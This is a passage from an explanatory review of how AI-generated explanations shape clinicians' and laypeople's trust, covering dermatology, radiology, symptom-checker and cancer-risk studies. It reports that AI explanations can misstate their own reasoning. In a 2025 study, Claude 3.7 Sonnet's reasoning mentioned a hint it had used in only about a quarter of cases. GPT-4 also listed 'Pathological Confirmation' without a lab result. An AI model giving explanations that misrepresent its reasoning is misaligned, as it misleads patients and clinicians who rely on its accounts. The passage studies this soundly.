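A guess at why an association holds could do harm if it raises a clinician's confidence as much as a tested explanation would, because the extra confidence would be unwarranted. Psychiatry has no agreed mechanism for depression or phobias to check the guess against, and a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any association.

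The psychologists also trusted the model more when it agreed with them. Agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, because it had learned from treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists and would tend to repeat any mistakes they shared. One participant recognized this problem, saying "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The psychologists still wanted evidence of the model's accuracy. Several would let it send clear cases to an interview but not diagnose anyone, and one objected to letting it turn patients away.

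### Causal content, wording and format

Doctors often prefer an explanation for reasons that have little to do with causes. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts for their colours and bars, and because the top features matched their experience. One clinician had expected the blood marker NT-proBNP to matter most. The heart releases more of it under strain, so it is a good sign of heart failure but not its cause. A match with the clinician's expectations was therefore reassuring about the prediction but gave no information about the cause.

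*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format in experiments with the general public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1, a method that removes one input at a time, than with SHAP. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. Participants seem to have preferred text, regardless of which method produced the explanation.

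The transfusion study should be grouped with these results until someone tests the medical content of its third format separately from the wording. The heatmap and ultrasound experiments varied information about the model and tested whether clinicians could use it. The Danish interviews show that some clinicians want causal content, but the researchers did not test the effect of providing it.

Of these studies, only the experiments by Vinas and colleagues compared doctors' causal beliefs with a known causal effect. They varied the label but not the reason for it, so they can't show how explaining a mechanism would affect those beliefs. To test this, researchers could extend the design by telling some doctors that the drug acts on a receptor that the "less sensitive" patients lack, and making this true for half of those doctors and false for the others. A useful explanation would help doctors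 identify the drug's effect when it was true, without making them slower to abandon the label when it was false.

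## Skin images and symptom checkers: what explanations do to patients' trust

The physicians who overrated a useless drug in the label experiments could at least see which patients recovered. Someone who asks an app about a mole usually sees only the answer and its explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health research group, that found one in three people used AI for health advice.

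### Moles and melanomas

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which laypeople and primary care physicians judged skin images with AI help. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the design and results in detail.

The first part involved 623 people without medical training, who learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. Each person then looked at 12 images and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a nevus, a harmless mole. A classifier's predictions were right for ten of the 12 images. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

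With AI, laypeople's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

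Written reasons led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They raised overall accuracy only because the classifier was right five times in six (5/6 × 13.4 − 1/6 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7). If the same effects held for a classifier that was right half the time, written reasons would lower accuracy by about four points. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the gain depended on the classifier's accuracy, saying, "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

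Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Half the images showed melanomas, so the figures imply that people correctly identified only about one more melanoma in every hundred. Fewer false alarms would save people worry and appointments, but missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake.

Laypeople were also poor judges of the written reasons. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written reasons still improved accuracy by about 12 points more than poorly rated heatmaps. According to Zewe, laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

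### Physicians on a harder test

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each image. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. On their own, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for only 11.5% of images. AI raised that by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, but the difference could be due to chance.

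Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians got very few diagnoses right before seeing the advice and their accuracy had little room to fall, whereas laypeople started near 70%. A physician who did not recognise a rash and then copied the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as wrong both before and after the advice.

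The study's measure of deference has the same weakness. It classes people as "deferential" if they gave no correct answers on the images the AI got wrong. Each physician usually saw two or three such images. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of them about three-quarters of the time, and so be classed as deferential. The measure works better for laypeople, who had only two possible answers and would often have been right without the AI.

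A comparison with 320 medical students somewhat supports the idea that experience helps. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Written reasons helped the physicians judge when they were right, though the reasons may not have made them right more often than a bare prediction would have. Without AI, the physicians' confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.08). With written reasons, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong.

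The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some answered before seeing it, then answered again with it. Others saw it first, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But among physicians given written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. For laypeople the average increase was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes little effort, but the evidence for it here depends partly on the flawed measure of deference.

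### What it takes to check a reason

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that knowledge matters because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

One of the study's images showed a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but harmless mole. The classifier called it a melanoma, and GPT-4V supplied the reason "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can check whether the mole is asymmetrical, but also needs to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical:

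Odds of melanoma after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | melanoma) / P(sign | harmless mole)

Suppose that 80% of melanomas are asymmetrical, compared with 10% of ordinary moles and 60% of dysplastic ones. If melanoma and the alternative are equally likely at first, asymmetry raises the probability of melanoma to 89% when the alternative is an ordinary mole, but only to 57% when it is a dysplastic one. A dermatologist has seen many dysplastic moles and has a sense of how little asymmetry helps to tell them from melanomas, whereas someone who has just read a list of warning signs knows only that melanomas tend to have them.

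This may be why explanations seem to help specialists more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to their experience, so perhaps all of them already knew enough to check the explanations.

Radiologists were also more accurate with written explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 real cases, each with at least one scan. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without an explanation. But GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its steps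 and in 15 when it did not. One extra correct case equals five points, so GPT-4's better diagnoses may account for much of the 7.2-point gain.

In one of these explanations, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed melanoma in a patient with a tumour in a blind eye. It listed "Pathological Confirmation" among its reasons, but the evidence under that heading was that surgeons had removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. The case description contained no laboratory result. A radiologist can catch this error, knowing that taking tissue does not confirm a diagnosis, but a patient could easily read the heading as proof.

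### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

The written explanations in the skin study sounded plausible, but they could have matched how the AI reached its diagnosis only by luck. One network made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, which had no access to that network's calculations, wrote the explanation. GPT-4V received the image and the diagnosis, with instructions to explain the diagnosis briefly from the image and add nothing else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

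If the network had classified the same mole as harmless, GPT-4V would have been asked to justify that answer instead. Anyone who treats its reasons as a second opinion is therefore counting the network's result twice. The reasons can still be useful if they point to something in the image that the reader can judge.

When a language model makes the diagnosis itself, its explanation may not describe its actual reasoning. Katie Matton and colleagues tested this in 2025, partly on medical questions. They changed details of the questions to see which ones affected a model's answers, then compared these with the details its explanations presented as important. Some explanations misrepresented which details had mattered. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the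 cases where the model used it. Newer models may do better, but patients cannot tell from the text whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning.

Even an explanation that is faithful to the model may be wrong about the body. For decades, doctors and advertisements told patients that depression comes from a chemical imbalance, usually a shortage of serotonin. This claim will appear many times in the training data of a language model trained on medical writing. In 2022 Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reviewed the research and found no consistent evidence for the serotonin theory, though other psychiatrists disputed parts of their analysis.

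A causal explanation can change what patients want. In a 2014 experiment, Joshua Kemp and colleagues gave students who had once been depressed a fake biological test and told some of them that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression. Those students became more pessimistic about recovering and found drugs more credible than psychotherapy, but did not blame themselves any less. Because the test result was invented, the change in their views had no medical basis.

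### Thinking that one understands the doctor

Patients often object to opaque algorithms without realizing how little they know about their doctor's reasoning. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) examines this in five experiments with 2,699 people and a test of online advertisements.

In the first experiment, participants read that either a doctor or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7, wrote down how they thought it worked, and rated their understanding again. Psychologists use this method to reveal the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand everyday things, such as zips, until they have to explain them.

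In Cadario (2020), a poster about an earlier stage of the research, people's average ratings of their own understanding fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Only the fall for the doctor was statistically significant, according to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020). People had overestimated their understanding of the doctor but were more realistic about the algorithm. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* suggests this may be because people imagine that others think as they do, which is easier with a human than with a machine.

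Writing an explanation narrowed the gap between the doctor and the algorithm from about 1.1 points to 0.7 but did not close it. Some of the remaining difference may be further illusion, but some may be real, since most people have had a doctor examine them and have at least a rough idea of what happens.

The researchers also tried to make algorithms seem more understandable. In one experiment, a simple diagram of how the algorithm compares moles raised people's rating of their understanding from 4.20 to 5.71 and their willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31. In the advertising test, which promoted a real skin cancer app, 6.36% of people who saw the advertisement clicked when it said that the algorithm checks how similar a mole's shape, size and colour are to those of cancerous moles, compared with 3.29% when it left out that detail.

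Cadario and colleagues see this as good news because medical AI often outperforms doctors and people are reluctant to use it. But neither the diagram nor the advertisement contained any evidence of accuracy. The makers of an app that missed half of all melanomas could truthfully use the same sentence and might get just as many clicks. More people would then use the app without any better reason to trust it.

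### When patients already know the disease

Prior knowledge may also affect how much patients want an explanation. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis (*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, 2021). Most people have heard of migraine, but far fewer know of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause blindness.

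The chatbot gave one of four responses:

- no explanation
- a list of the inputs that influenced the diagnosis
- social proof, which appeals to other people's behaviour or experience
- a counterfactual explanation

The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to trust for either migraine (P = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (P = 0.09). Trust differed between the two diseases for three of the four responses, including the one with no explanation.

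Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter little when people already know a disease and more when they have something to learn. This is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly because the diseases also differ in how serious and how common they are, and either difference may affect how much people trust a chatbot's diagnosis.

The paper also points out a conflict between the aims of a symptom checker's maker and those of its users. The company wants users to trust the app enough to follow its advice, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms. A good explanation can serve both aims when the diagnosis is correct, but when the diagnosis is wrong, an explanation that persuades users to follow the app's advice will harm them.

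People's preference for explanations with a single cause can make this worse. Woodcock and colleagues describe an older experiment about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy alone rather than by a combination of too little exercise, glandular fever and a stomach virus. One cause is often more probable than three unrelated ones, but many older patients have several illnesses at once.

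### Reading a cancer-risk explanation

The cancer-risk study whose participants preferred text to charts also tested whether they understood what they had read. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, after excluding people who failed an attention check. Participants read about invented patients who might have stomach or gullet cancer, along with a risk estimate from QCancer, a British prediction tool.

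One patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated the risk at 31.9%. The Occlusion-1 method replaced one feature at a time with a healthy person's value and reported how far the estimate fell.

| Feature | Change replaced by the method | Effect on predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty swallowing | None | 30.8 points |
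| Age | 40 instead of 65 | 28.7 points |
| Indigestion | None | 22.1 points |
| Heavy smoking | Non-smoker | 17.7 points |
| Loss of appetite | None | 11.3 points |

These five numbers add up to about 111 points, far more than the total risk. Each one is calculated with everything else about the patient held the same, so they are not shares of the risk. Without the difficulty swallowing, for example, the predicted risk would be only 1.1%, so removing the other features too could lower it by at most 1.1 points.

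Most participants could pick out the most important feature. Rago and colleagues then asked them to choose the meaning of the percentages from four definitions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The estimated success rates for the two methods, converted from odds, were about 24% and 32% among the public and 24% and 39% among the students. Only the students' 39%, for Occlusion-1, was reliably better than guessing. Yet participants' average ratings of their own understanding ranged from about 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10. The researchers acknowledge that the definitions may have been too difficult, but a patient at home would face the same difficulty.

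The wording could also lead patients to make the same causal mistake as the insulin score in the kidney simulation. The text version stated that indigestion "increased this risk" by 22 points. Indigestion can be a symptom of the cancer, so relieving it with an antacid would not remove a tumour and could delay the diagnosis. Smoking does raise the risk of these cancers, but quitting would not immediately lower this patient's risk to that of someone who had never smoked.

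### What patients need to know

In 2022, the philosopher Rune Nyrup and the AI ethics researcher Diana Robinson proposed explanatory pragmatism, the view that an explanation succeeds if it lets a particular audience draw the inferences they need for a particular purpose. Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with severe disorders of consciousness will recover. An engineer and a family deciding about treatment need different things from an explanation of the model's predictions.

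Applied to someone with a suspicious mole, the account suggests separate answers for separate decisions.

| Patient's purpose | Useful information |
| --- | --- |
| Decide whether to see a doctor | How often the app misses melanomas on similar skin |
| Decide whether this result is reliable | Whether the photograph was clear and what the app may have misread |
| Decide whether to have the mole removed | The benefits and risks of removal |
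| Avoid another melanoma | Evidence about the effects of sunlight and sunscreen |
| Understand why it happened | The known causes, and how much nobody can determine for one person |

The first two purposes require no knowledge of what causes melanoma, but the others require some causal knowledge, even if only of a causal effect. On this account, an explanation can satisfy a patient and still be bad, because a patient who infers something false from it has not got what they needed. Researchers could therefore test an explanation by asking patients what they would do next and checking whether the evidence supports that choice.

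In *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, heart patients expected AI to be more accurate than humans in many cases but rejected "invisible black box" systems. Doctors can supply some of the missing explanation. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* cites studies in which cancer-risk tools helped GPs explain why they were or were not referring a patient. It also warns that too much information could overwhelm people, and it is unclear how much understanding is enough. Plain wording matters too, because one in seven people in the UK would struggle to read a medicine label, according to a figure Woodcock and colleagues cite.

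### Telling patients that nobody knows

Doctors understandably fear that patients will trust them less if they admit ignorance. In 1987 the British GP K. B. Thomas reported a trial with 200 patients who had symptoms but no definite diagnosis. Thomas gave half of them a firm diagnosis and promised that they would feel better within days. Thomas told the others, "I cannot be certain what is the matter with you." Two weeks later, 64% of the first group said they were better, compared with 39% of the second.

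This result is uncomfortable for anyone who favours honesty, because the first group's diagnoses were more certain than the evidence justified. But Thomas also promised that group a quick recovery, which may have helped more than the diagnosis. A doctor can often truthfully say that symptoms usually pass while admitting that their cause is unclear.

Patients may also hear "we don't know the cause" as "there is nothing wrong with you". In 1999 Peter Salmon and colleagues published interviews with patients whose symptoms their doctors could not explain. Many felt that doctors had denied that the symptoms were real. They valued explanations that offered a tangible mechanism, removed blame and suggested something they could do.

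It may help to separate what is known from what is not. A doctor prescribing metformin can explain that trials show it lowers blood sugar and that researchers still disagree about how. The patient then has a good reason to take the drug and no false explanation to unlearn. Thomas's trial concerned uncertainty about the diagnosis, not about how a treatment known to work has its effect, so it does not show how patients would react to this.

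Better evidence exists on AI systems that express uncertainty. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly, apparently mainly because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Lower trust was better founded in this case, which supports Xu's view in Columbia DBMI's article that health AI should sometimes warn people not to rely heavily on its answer.

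Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. "Nobody knows how this drug works" is also impersonal, so it might do little to lower patients' trust in a good treatment or to make them question a wrong diagnosis.
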